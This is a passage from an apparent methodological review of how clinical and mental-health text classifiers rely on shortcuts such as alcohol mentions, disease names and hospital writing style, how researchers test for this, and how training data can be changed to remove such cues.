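Sakib and colleagues' full results include exceptions to their claim that removing the cues consistently lowered false positives. When Llama-3.1-70B was given three worked examples, removing alcohol mentions from notes without recorded alcohol use raised its false positive rate from 11.7% to 16.2%. Such notes may contain statements like "no alcohol or drugs", which become harder to interpret with words removed.

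### Differences between men and women

For notes that recorded alcohol use, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of the men and 53.7% of the women. In the other notes, the rates were nearly equal, at 28.4% for men and 29.1% for women. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the model uses the patient's gender as a cue and that this adds to the bias from alcohol use.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The percentages are consistent with 74 of 104 men and 22 of 41 women, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The researchers also compared different patients' notes instead of changing the gender in the same note, so the men's notes may have differed in other ways, such as describing heavier drinking. Another model, Qwen-72B, made more errors about women (68.3%) than men (60.6%) in the notes that recorded alcohol use.

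The figures for notes that recorded both drinking and smoking are also inconsistent. The reported rates are 84.6% for men and 81.8% for women, but 73.3% for all patients. An overall rate has to lie between the rates for the two groups, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to different notes.

### Examples, warnings and fine-tuning

Sakib and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by giving Llama-3.1-70B three worked examples, then up to eight. They also told it to reason step by step before answering, or warned it never to assume that one behaviour implies another. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on annotated notes from the same source. The table gives false positive rates in per cent, with the difference in percentage points.

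| Model and method | Alcohol use recorded | No alcohol use recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 66.2 | 28.8 | 37.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3 | 11.7 | 36.6 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5 | 10.8 | 34.7 |
| Warning | 40.7 | 5.4 | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8 | 6.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning | 73.1 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning | 32.4 | 12.2 | 20.2 |

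Every method lowered the error rates, and step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the rate for notes that recorded alcohol use. But the better measure of alcohol's effect is the difference in error rates between notes that recorded alcohol use and notes that didn't. Examples and warnings hardly changed this difference; they made the model less likely to report drug use in general. Only step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning clearly reduced the difference, and even after fine-tuning, the error rate was more than twice as high when a note recorded alcohol use.

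Training on medical text did not prevent the errors. With three examples, Llama3-Med42-70B, a model adapted for clinical use, had a false positive rate of 66.9% for notes that recorded alcohol use, compared with 48.3% for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the Med42 model's rate to 48.3%, while the warning lowered it only to 62.8%.

Comparing the groups shows whether smoking contributes to a model's errors. When given three examples, Qwen-72B wrongly reported drug use in about 53% of the notes whether or not they recorded smoking, so smoking can't explain its high error rate. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its error rate for notes that recorded alcohol use from 62.8% to 29.0%.

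Sakib and colleagues reported false positive rates because a false record of drug use can stigmatise a patient and affect their care, but they did not report recall. The warning told the model to answer "none" when a note did not mention something, so it may have lowered recall as well as false positives. The published figures therefore do not show which method is best overall for extracting drug use.

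### When the symptoms are real

A model can also draw a false clinical inference from accurate information about the patient. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, came across this error while testing whether a language model they had trained on about 378,000 family medicine notes would reveal patients' diagnoses. They gave the model details about a patient, such as a name and appointment date, and had it generate a note. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then judged whether the note disclosed a particular diagnosis. The six diagnoses were depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV and abortion.

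One of the researchers labelled 300 of the generated notes without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researcher and the judge agreed on 85% of the notes, with a kappa of 0.72. The judge missed no diagnosis that the researcher found, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong.

The judge also had to quote its evidence, which made its errors traceable. In 18 of the 51 positive verdicts, it cited only symptoms, and 15 of these were wrong (17% precision). In the other 33, it cited a named diagnosis or a medication, with or without symptoms, and only four were wrong (88% precision).

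Suppose a note says that a patient sleeps badly and has lost interest in her garden. Both details describe the patient and are possible symptoms of depression. They make depression more likely, but she may instead be grieving, in pain or working night shifts. A judge that concludes from this note that she has depression has identified the symptoms correctly but drawn too strong a conclusion from them. It makes the same error as a judge that infers an anxiety disorder from one sentence expressing fear about Parkinson's disease.

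A model would make a topic-word error if it diagnosed a patient with depression because her note mentioned her mother's depression or a leaflet she received about it, neither of which describes her own symptoms. Under its instructions, the judge had to answer "ambiguous" if a note mentioned a diagnosis only in a family history or in general information. Fifteen of the judge's 19 errors rested on symptoms alone, so reliance on the name of a condition can explain at most four.

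The instructions probably also caused many of the symptom errors. The judge had to answer "positive" if a reader could reasonably guess the diagnosis from the note, and the instructions explicitly counted symptoms as evidence. The researcher who checked the verdicts had different instructions and looked for notes that described the patient as having the diagnosis. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how much evidence a positive verdict requires, and clearer instructions might have prevented it.

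Ronaghi and colleagues then reviewed every positive label based only on symptoms. For generated notes, they changed 890 of 1,084 such labels (82%) to negative. GPT-5 had also labelled real patients from their medical records, and the study used those labels as the correct answers. The researchers changed 118 of the 186 symptom-only labels in that set (63%).

### Learning which hospital wrote a note

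Besides facts about the patient, such as alcohol use and symptoms, a model can use signs of where a note was written, much as the pneumonia models used metal tokens in chest X-rays. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem confounding by provenance. It can arise when developers combine notes from hospitals that differ both in wording and in how often the label is positive.

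They studied the full collection from which Sakib and colleagues took their notes. It contains 1,877 social histories of MIMIC-III intensive care patients and 2,528 of chronic pain patients at the University of Washington. The annotators found past or current drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes. Much of this difference probably comes from how researchers chose notes to annotate, not from how common drug abuse was at each place. A model trained on the combined notes can still learn to treat wording typical of the Washington notes as a sign that drug abuse is about twice as likely. Sakib and colleagues used only the MIMIC notes, so the difference between the two sources does not explain their results for alcohol.

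To measure the effect, Ding and colleagues selected training notes so that 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive. They then assembled many test sets in which these proportions varied but the overall share of positive notes stayed the same. The performance of ordinary logistic regression fell as more of the positive test notes came from MIMIC, whereas a classifier that ignored the source should have performed about the same on every test set.

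They tried to prevent this with a method called backdoor adjustment. During training, the classifier also receives a feature that states which hospital wrote each note. It can then attribute the difference in rates to the hospital itself and has less reason to attribute it to the hospital's vocabulary. When it classifies a new note, it calculates the probability as if the note came from each hospital in turn and takes a weighted average:

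P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Here x is the text, y is the label, z is the hospital, and P(z) is that hospital's share of the training notes. Suppose each hospital supplied half the notes, and the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.6 for a new note with the hospital set to Washington and 0.3 with it set to MIMIC. The adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, regardless of where the note came from.

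Ding and colleagues measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. With single words as features, the ordinary classifier scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across the test sets they show, and the adjusted one scored between 0.90 and 0.94. Adjustment raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04 when many of the positive notes came from MIMIC. It lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02 when more of them came from Washington, because the pattern the ordinary classifier had learned about Washington notes was then correct.

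The smallest Llama 2 model was only slightly less sensitive to a hospital's style than a model using single words, even though it had learned from far more varied text. This result comes from a follow-up study by Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*. They used Llama 2 and a smaller language model, Sentence-BERT, to convert the notes into numbers, trained logistic regression on these, and measured how steeply performance changed as the source of the positive notes shifted. In one comparison, the slope was 0.012 for the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.016 for single words. The abstract describes language models as having some built-in robustness, but the discussion of this comparison says they have no innate advantage over single words. The figures fit the discussion better. Adjustment reduced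 the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005 in one setting, but it made less difference for Llama 2.

These shifts were simulated, but models also do worse when moved between real hospitals. Models that detect self-harm from the notes emergency department staff write when patients arrive, for example, often work well within one hospital and less well at another. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) compared such notes from two emergency departments and found that differences in vocabulary, topics and predictive words went along with weaker performance across sites. This association does not show how much of the loss comes from writing style, since the patients may differ too.

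*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) points to templates and automatically imported data as a source of associations that don't hold at other institutions. In the family practice notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used, some passages appeared word for word in the records of more than 8,000 patients. Such a passage contains little information about any one patient, but it may identify the template that produced it.

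According to *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), whether clinicians use a term neutrally or to judge the patient depends closely on their specialty and institution. A model trained on notes from a single hospital may therefore still learn to recognise the department.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, looked for this risk in 5,201 excerpts from medical records that annotators had labelled for stigmatising language. They measured how strongly each attribute of a note was associated with the label and how easily a model could detect that attribute from the text. In two of the three tasks, one on whether patients follow medical advice and the other on how they look and behave, clinical specialty was more strongly associated with the label than the patient's race or sex was.

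This method measures a risk in the data and does not show that a model uses the shortcut. However, in an earlier analysis, models trained on the same excerpts seemed to encode little about race and sex beyond what the specialty revealed, which is consistent with the shortcut. A model that relies on specialty may still lead to unequal treatment. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the dataset were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so an error about either department would mainly affect one group.

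## How can one show that a model relies on a topic word?

When a classifier marks a neurologist's summary as distressed, the word "Parkinson's" is a likely cause, but the classifier may have responded to "destroys" or to the length of the sentence instead. Researchers can test this in several ways. Tests that change a text and measure how the output changes rule out more alternative explanations than tests that only observe how a model handles texts as people wrote them.

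Each test needs a candidate word, which may come from knowledge of the subject or from a statistic such as the one Gardner and colleagues used to list suspicious words. *UNMASK* has a language model propose patterns after seeing examples, but each pattern must be a rule that a program can check, such as whether certain words occur or how long the text is. "The post sounds clinical" would not qualify, because someone would have to judge it.

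### Comparing errors with and without the word

The simplest method is to split the test texts by whether they contain the topic word and compare the error rates of the two groups. This works only if the test set includes calm, reliably labelled texts about the illness, and many collections have hardly any.

Even a small sample of errors can suggest that a model relies on the topic. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) used a language model to find posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that contained explicit evidence of one of seven disorders, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Three researchers checked 100 posts the model had marked and found 12 errors. Most were in posts for caregivers or educational posts, especially about autism, as one would expect if the model relied on the topic. But educational posts also mention treatments and hospitals more often than other posts, so the errors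 cannot show which words misled the model.

Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on Reddit in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*. They averaged the predictions of three language models to sort posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation, using each post's forum as its label. The average F1 score for the four classes was 0.844 on all test posts and 0.792 on the 54.6% that never named a condition. The names may have helped, but posts without them may also be vaguer and harder to classify for other reasons. The schizophrenia class, which counts for a quarter of the score, had only 75 posts in the full test set.

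### Training on part of the input

A researcher can also train a classifier on a part of the input that should be unrelated to the label. If the classifier still predicts the label, the data contain a shortcut. The depression models trained only on the interviewer's questions are an example. For topic words, one could train a classifier on only the disease names in each post.

*The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) separated vocabulary from style in four collections of English posts. In two, people judged whether each post expressed distress. The other two had automatic labels based on self-reported diagnoses, keywords or forum membership. Hassan trained one simple classifier on fragments of words and another on 154 measures of style, such as sentence rhythm and the use of negation.

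On Twitter posts with human labels, the style classifier had an F1 score of 0.701 and the vocabulary classifier 0.661. On Twitter posts with automatic labels, the scores were 0.504 and 0.522. Hassan compares the two gaps by subtraction:

(0.701 − 0.661) − (0.504 − 0.522) = 0.058

The positive result means that vocabulary was more useful, relative to style, for predicting the automatic labels. Vocabulary and style are not fully separated, because 110 of the 154 style measures count words in categories such as emotion. A stricter classifier used six features, five of them based only on parts of speech, so it could hardly detect the topic. It still scored 0.586 on the Twitter posts with human labels, compared with 0.398 for always choosing the more common class. Some signs of distress can therefore be detected with almost no information about the topic.

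Adding vocabulary to the style measures lowered the score on both collections with human labels, by 0.072 on average. Hassan reports a slight average increase for the collections with automatic labels, but the score rose only on Twitter (from 0.504 to 0.567) and fell on Reddit (from 0.681 to 0.658).

Tests of this kind show what a model could learn from the data. They do not prove that any particular model uses the shortcut, because a model trained on the full text might still rely on better evidence.

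### Testing on unseen topics

When Wegge and Klinger withheld a topic from training, their emotion classifiers did worse on that topic, but either a topic shortcut or unfamiliar words could explain the drop. Withholding the same number of texts at random and comparing the two drops could partly separate these explanations.

Jin and colleagues' dataset allows a related test, because it contains posts by the same people on and off the topic. They collected posts from Weibo communities devoted to a disorder, then posts from the personal timelines of people who took part in them. A classifier that works on the community posts but fails on the timelines may have learned the communities' language.

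The timelines may also contain less distress to detect. Negative emotion words were 2.50 percentage points more common among users who disclosed depression than among controls in the community posts, but only 1.14 points more common on the timelines. A classifier that ignored topic words and relied only on expressed emotion would probably do worse on the timelines too.

### Word attribution

Attribution methods divide a model's score for one text among the words in that text, which is easy in logistic regression. In the first example of a distress classifier, "Parkinson's" added 2.0 to the patient's score and "terrified" added 2.5.

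For their neural networks, Boulila and colleagues used a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real text, and records how sensitive the score is to each part of the input along the way:

attribution of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

Here F is the model's score, x is the real input, x′ is the blank input, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is how fast the score changes as part i of the input changes. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its parts.

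A word can have a large attribution even when the decision does not depend on it. Without the 2.0 points from "Parkinson's", the classifier would still label the patient as distressed, but it would no longer label the neurologist as distressed.

Researchers should therefore check attributions by removing the highlighted words. Boulila and colleagues combined three models and ran this test on posts that the combination classified correctly but at least one of the models got wrong. They removed the five words whose attributions differed most between the correct models and the incorrect one. The combination then got 58% of these posts wrong, compared with 12% when they removed random words. The highlighted words clearly affected the classifications, but they may not have been topic words.

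Asking a language model to explain its answer is a poor way to show that it relies on a topic word. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Psychometrics* that such an explanation can be plausible without accurately describing how the model produced its prediction.

### Deleting or replacing the word

One can test a word's influence directly by deleting it, as Sakib and colleagues did with mentions of alcohol in medical notes. When Boulila and colleagues masked the names of conditions in their Reddit test posts, the average F1 score fell from 0.844 to 0.753. The score for schizophrenia fell most, from 0.764 to 0.537, while the score for suicidal ideation hardly changed (0.969 to 0.965).

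The models were not trained on masked posts, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar text. As a control, the researchers masked words about Reddit itself, which occurred in 17.7% of posts, and the score changed by only 0.001. This suggests that masking a few words does little harm by itself, though removing "subreddit" usually damages a sentence less than removing "schizophrenia".

Replacing the topic word can keep the sentence grammatical, but the new word has its own meaning. If a language model does the editing, someone must check that it changed nothing else. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), a model told to replace only the masked words occasionally changed others.

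Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried both deletion and replacement in *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories*. They trained classifiers to distinguish posts in a Reddit forum for anxiety and depression from personal stories in other forums, such as those about relationships. A second collection added posts from cooking and healthy eating forums to the controls. The label was again forum membership, although the paper describes those who posted in the anxiety and depression forum as people with self-declared depression.

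The researchers used word clouds to choose ten key words and their variants for each training set. They then deleted these words from the test posts or replaced each with "nothing". They compared BERT, a general language model, with MentalBERT, a version trained further on mental health text, and with simpler classifiers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of both language models and two classifiers that used single words as features.

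| Test posts and model | Original | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal stories** | | | |
| BERT | 95.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| MentalBERT | 96.0 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 93.3 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Support vector machine | 93.1 | 91.6 | 90.1 |
| **Mixed posts** | | | |
| BERT | 95.9 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| MentalBERT | 96.2 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 93.1 | 92.3 | 91.0 |
| Support vector machine | 91.9 | 88.8 | 86.6 |

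Tang and colleagues conclude that MentalBERT and the simpler models depend on topic words more than BERT does. The difference is clear for the support vector machine but not for MentalBERT. When the researchers deleted topic words from the personal stories, both language models' scores fell by 0.6 percentage points, or about 18 of 3,070 posts. They base their conclusion on significance tests, in which MentalBERT's change was significant (p < 0.01) and BERT's was not (p = 0.84). But a significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other do not establish that the models differ. When they replaced the words instead, neither model's change on these stories was significant.

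The small drops do not rule out that either model relies on the topic, because the ten deleted words are a small part of a forum's vocabulary and related words remain. The list also was not limited to words about illness. In the paper's example of the procedure, the deleted words are "relationship" and "friend".

Tang and colleagues wanted a tool that would still work when people do not name their condition. Deleting the condition's name suits that purpose because it shows whether a model would miss a depressed writer who never used the word. The neurologist has the opposite problem, because her text contains the word and triggers a false alarm. To test for that, one must insert the disease name into neutral texts, or delete it from neutral texts about the disease and see whether the false alarms disappear. Controls from relationship and cooking forums offer few neutral texts about the disease.

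### Content validity

A model can also predict a label well while missing much of what the label means. Psychologists check questionnaires for content validity, the extent to which a test covers the full range of what it is meant to measure. A depression questionnaire that covered only sleep would have low content validity, even if sleep problems predicted the diagnosis well. Low and colleagues apply this idea to text models, warning that a model for eating disorders can fail to recognise "anorexia" and still do well on a test set where the word is rare.

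They tested this with conversations from Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service. Counsellors had recorded each conversation's issue, such as suicide, bullying or an eating disorder, and the models had to separate conversations about one issue from conversations about others. The researchers also gave the models lists of typical words and phrases for each issue. Every clinician who rated these expressions had given them the highest mark for how well they represented the issue.

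One method needed no training. It converted each phrase in a conversation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how close any phrase came to a typical expression of the issue. The table compares this method with two word lists and a small language model.

| Method | AUC on conversations | Typical expressions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one typical expression | 0.82 | 51% |
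| Similarity to many typical expressions | 0.82 | 100% |
| LIWC, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.82 | 77% |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.86 | 99% |
| Gemma 7B, no training for the task | 0.82 | 91% |

Four of the methods predicted the counsellors' labels equally well, but the share of typical expressions they recognised ranged from half to all. Comparing only the AUCs would not have revealed this difference. The comparison of recognised expressions favours the lexicon classifier and the method with many typical expressions, because both used the Suicide Risk Lexicon, the source of those expressions.

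A model can recognise all the expressions it is tested on and still raise false alarms. A program that marked every text containing "anorexia" would never miss that expression, but it would also mark a dietitian's leaflet. A fuller test would put the same expressions into neutral sentences and count how many of those sentences the model marks.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two texts that differ in only one respect. The tests with disability terms kept a sentence neutral and changed the condition it named. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) instead kept the topic and changed the emotion.

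Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 192 short passages in the third person, each meant to convey one of eight strong emotions, such as rage, terror, grief or admiration. They cover six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal, medical failure and caring for a relative, with four passages for each combination of emotion and situation. No passage may contain a word for its emotion, a close synonym or a phrase such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the passages with the NRC Emotion Lexicon and VADER, and rewrote those flagged.

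Each passage has a neutral version with the same characters, setting and objects, and about the same length. In one 82-word passage about rage, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawals. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the 81-word neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%, and the man checks his phone and updates a spreadsheet.

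Keeman then ran a seven-class emotion classifier, a neural network trained on Reddit comments, on the passages. It identified the intended emotion in only 5.2% of the keyword-free passages, below the 14.3% expected from random guessing. On texts that contained emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time.

The classifier could still partly distinguish emotional from neutral passages. On average, it gave emotional passages a 0.439 probability of being emotional and their neutral partners 0.236. The paper's test statistic implies that a random emotional passage scored higher than a random neutral one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Keeman concludes that the classifier detects the presence of emotion but cannot identify which emotion.

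The 5.2% may exaggerate that weakness. The probability of being emotional is probably one minus the probability the classifier assigned to a "neutral" class. If so, the classifier gave even the emotional passages a higher probability of being neutral than emotional on average, and many of its errors may have been "neutral" rather than the wrong emotion. The comparison with 82.5% is also unmatched, because the texts with emotion words were personal accounts from crowd-enVENT, whereas Keeman's passages are third-person fiction. Adding one emotion word to each of Keeman's passages would be a cleaner test of how much the classifier depends on such words.

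A model could separate the pairs without tracking emotion. Keeman argues that this is impossible in principle because nothing else differs systematically. The pairs do exclude emotion words, but the emotional passages still contain words associated with bad events, such as "died" and "withdrawal". Even VADER gave the two sets significantly different scores, and it clearly had not detected the emotions, since its median score was slightly positive for grief and negative for admiration.

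### Probes inside a model

Many researchers look for emotion inside a language model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. If the probe can predict the emotion from these numbers, they conclude that the model represents the emotion. But if the test sentence is "I am furious", the probe may have detected only a representation of the word "furious". Researchers who try to control a model by strengthening or weakening the "emotion" that a probe has located may likewise be changing only the representation of a word.

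Keeman's earlier paper, *Whether, Not Which* (2026), tested whether models detect emotion without emotion words. It used 96 emotional passages that contained no such words, each paired with a neutral one. In six models from the Llama and Gemma families, probes separated the emotional passages from the neutral ones perfectly. Probes for the specific emotion did only 1% to 7% worse than on texts with emotion words. The models' internal numbers therefore contain information about emotional situations that does not depend on emotion words.

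The probe may still be using something other than emotion. To make topic a less useful cue, the earlier set presented each emotion in three kinds of situation. Grief, for example, followed a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship, so words about death were not enough to identify it. Keeman later raised the number to six, to make responses to an emotion easier to distinguish from responses to a situation such as financial betrayal. The new set also includes 48 vivid passages with no human stakes, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass. A probe that also responds to these is probably detecting vivid writing. However, one person wrote all the passages, so a probe could also be detecting that writer's habits.

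Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal numbers. The model may not use it in its answer, so researchers have to alter those numbers and see whether the answer changes.

Keeman's pairs also cannot show whether a probe relies partly on topic words, because the two texts in each pair share a topic. A probe that responded only to topic could not tell them apart, but one that responded to both emotion and topic could separate every pair and still score a calm text about Parkinson's higher than a calm text about recycling. Measuring both influences requires texts that vary in both emotion and topic.

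### The two-by-two test

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, used such a crossed design to test chatbots. Simulated users became increasingly distressed over a conversation, with or without a delusional belief. The chatbots recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but delusional framing reduced how often they directed the user to help by a factor of up to 4.5. Varying distress alone would not have revealed this. Two raters with clinical training checked a sample of the simulated users' messages. They agreed with the intended level of distress better (kappa 0.81) than with the intended presence or absence of delusion (0.57), so the contrast between delusional and non-delusional messages was less clear.

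For a topic word, one can fill the four cells with versions of the same sentence:

- **Name and distress:** "I spent the morning sorting leaflets about Parkinson's, and I could not stop crying."
- **Name only:** "I spent the morning sorting leaflets about Parkinson's, and I finished before lunch."
- **Distress only:** "I spent the morning sorting leaflets about recycling, and I could not stop crying."
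- **Neither:** "I spent the morning sorting leaflets about recycling, and I finished before lunch."

Suppose a researcher writes 40 such sets, runs a distress classifier on them and obtains these average probabilities of distress, which are invented:

| | Distress present | Distress absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Disease name present** | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **Disease name absent** | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The effect of distress is the difference between the columns, averaged over the rows:

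[(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.70 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.45

The effect of the disease name is the difference between the rows, averaged over the columns:

[(0.90 − 0.70) + (0.60 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.35

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes when the other is present:

(0.90 − 0.60) − (0.70 − 0.10) = −0.30

On average, distress changes this classifier's score more than the disease name does. Because the interaction is negative, the name adds more to the score of calm texts (0.50) than to that of distressed ones (0.20). With a threshold of 0.5, adding the name changes the label of the average calm text from "not distressed" to "distressed". A deletion test on distressed texts alone would miss this, because removing the name lowers their average score only from 0.90 to 0.70, which leaves their label unchanged.

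Part of the interaction may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, which leaves less room for the name to raise a score that is already high. To check this, one can convert each probability p to log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], which have no upper limit. For logistic regression, these are simply the score z before the sigmoid function. The four values become 2.20 and 0.41 in the top row and 0.85 and −2.20 in the bottom row, so the interaction is

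(2.20 − 0.41) − (0.85 + 2.20) = −1.26

The interaction remains in log-odds, so the limit on probabilities does not fully explain it. In the logistic regression example with "Parkinson's" and "terrified", by contrast, the interaction is −0.22 in probabilities but exactly zero in log-odds, because that classifier adds the two words' weights.

The researcher should also calculate the effects separately for each of the 40 sets. If the name's effect on calm texts averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20 / √40, or about 0.03, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.56. Repeating the test with another illness and with an unfamiliar surname in place of "Parkinson's" would show whether the classifier responds to this disease, to illness in general or to any rare name.

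## Can the training data be changed to remove the shortcut?

A developer who finds that a distress classifier relies on "Parkinson's" can try to change the training texts so that the name no longer predicts the label. In the invented corpus, 800 of the 820 posts that name the disease come from distressed writers. The change has to remove that correlation without also hiding the signs of distress.

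### Masking the disease name

The easiest remedy is to replace "Parkinson's" with a neutral placeholder, both in the training data and in every text the classifier later receives. The same placeholder has to replace other names too, such as those of towns and companies. Otherwise it would appear only where "Parkinson's" had been and would predict distress just as well.

Even careful masking hides only the disease name, leaving related words that can still predict distress. Suppose levodopa, a common Parkinson's drug, is mentioned in 60% of both the distressed and the control posts that name the disease, and in no other posts. "Levodopa" then appears in 480 distressed posts and 12 control posts, so P(distressed | "levodopa") is 480/492, or 97.6%, the same as for the disease name. The drug appears in fewer posts than the disease name, but many of the remaining posts mention clinics, specialists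 or symptoms. If five such words each appear in 40% of the posts about Parkinson's, independently of one another, 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of these posts contain at least one of them.

Jin and colleagues tried masking on their Weibo posts. For each of seven disorders, they trained logistic regression to distinguish people in the disorder's online communities from controls. They masked the disorders' names, then clinical terms as well. The table gives the average F1 scores.

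| Posts used | Original text | Names masked | Names and clinical terms masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community posts | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.936 |
| Personal timelines | 0.842 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

Masking the terms hardly changed the scores. The classifiers may have detected real differences in mood, but they may also have used the topic words that remained. The masked terms occurred in only 19.7% of the community posts and 4.6% of the timeline posts. The classifiers may also have recognized the controls by their vocabulary, because the researchers had found them by searching for 20 everyday words such as "breakfast", "shopping" and "hot pot", which masking does not remove.

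### Leaving out posts about the illness

Leaving out whole posts removes the related words along with the name. Wolohan, Hiraga and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this in *Detecting Linguistic Traces of Depression in Topic-Restricted Text*, collecting the Reddit histories of 12,106 people. They counted 4,947 people as depressed for having started a thread in the site's depression forum. The 7,159 controls had started one in AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum.

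Masking the word "depression" would leave in "psychiatrist", "therapist", "Prozac" and "Xanax", which were among the words most typical of the depressed group. The researchers therefore withheld everything people had posted in 17 forums related to depression. Their classifiers were support vector machines that used word counts, word fragments and LIWC scores.

| Training posts | Test posts | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
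|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 81.8% | .786 | .729 |
| All | Depression forums withheld | 78.0% | .732 | .648 |
| Depression forums withheld | Depression forums withheld | 78.7% | .752 | .681 |

The accuracy figures understate the loss. Withholding the posts left 623 of the depressed users with too little text to include, so a program that always answered "control" would have been right 62.3% of the time instead of 59.1%. The best classifier's lead over that program shrank from 22.7 percentage points to 16.4. That is still substantial, and Wolohan and colleagues conclude that depression leaves traces in writing on other subjects.

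However, the filter excluded posts by forum, so a remark about antidepressants in a gaming forum stayed in the data. The filter also removed some expressed emotion. Sadness words fell from about 0.64% to 0.50% of the depressed users' words, compared with 0.39% for the controls.

Two Reddit datasets from the same period have this exclusion built in. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (Yates, Cohan and Goharian, 2017) introduced the Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset (RSDD), with 9,210 people who had disclosed a diagnosis and 107,274 controls. The controls had never posted in a mental health forum or used a term related to depression or mental health. On its own, this rule would have made every such term a perfect sign of a diagnosis, as happened in the schizophrenia study by Ernala and colleagues. Yates and colleagues therefore deleted every post by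 a diagnosed user that was in a mental health forum or contained such a term.

Their best neural network then reached an F1 score of 0.65, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.57. The phrases that influenced it most included "i'm so sorry", "sometimes i" and "my son was". None of these names an illness, but how they relate to depression is unclear.

In *SMHD*, Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to nine conditions, including schizophrenia and autism. They found that diagnosed users were more likely than controls to use words such as "depressed" in almost any forum, even one about politics, so filtering by forum alone would not have been enough. They also removed posts containing mental health terms, but acknowledge that some relevant terms may have remained. Diagnosed users in four of the nine groups still used LIWC's health words slightly more than controls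 did, by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations.

These datasets are old, but researchers still use them. *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) uses SMHD and cites the exclusion as a way to reduce topic bias.

The exclusion means that psychiatrists, health reporters and carers who write about mental health can't be controls, so the data contain no text about the illness by anyone, calm or distressed. A classifier trained from scratch on these data would learn nothing about the name of the illness. A pretrained language model may still associate the name with distress, and a test on the same dataset would never reveal that association.

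### Matching the controls

Patients and controls can also differ in their other interests, as the pop fans and horoscope readers on Twitter did. Yates and colleagues dealt with this by comparing where people posted. They worked out what share of each person's posts went to each forum, then gave every diagnosed user the 12 controls with the smallest Hellinger distance:

H = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of two people's posts in forum i. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two people have no forum in common. Someone who divides their posts equally between gaming and cooking is 0.54 away from someone who posts only about gaming. Cohan and colleagues used a looser rule, which required a control to share one forum with the diagnosed user and have between half and twice as many posts. Even so, they could not find nine controls for 45% of the diagnosed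 users, mainly because so few people had never used a mental health term.

Two people in the same gaming forum may still differ in how openly they talk about their private lives. Harrigian and Dredze suspected that their classifiers were detecting this trait, and they recommend propensity score matching. The developer first estimates each person's chance of belonging to the diagnosed group from traits such as age, activity and openness, then pairs each diagnosed person with a control whose chance is about the same. This method can only balance measured traits. Also, if depression itself leads people to write more about their feelings, matching on openness removes part of what the classifier should detect.

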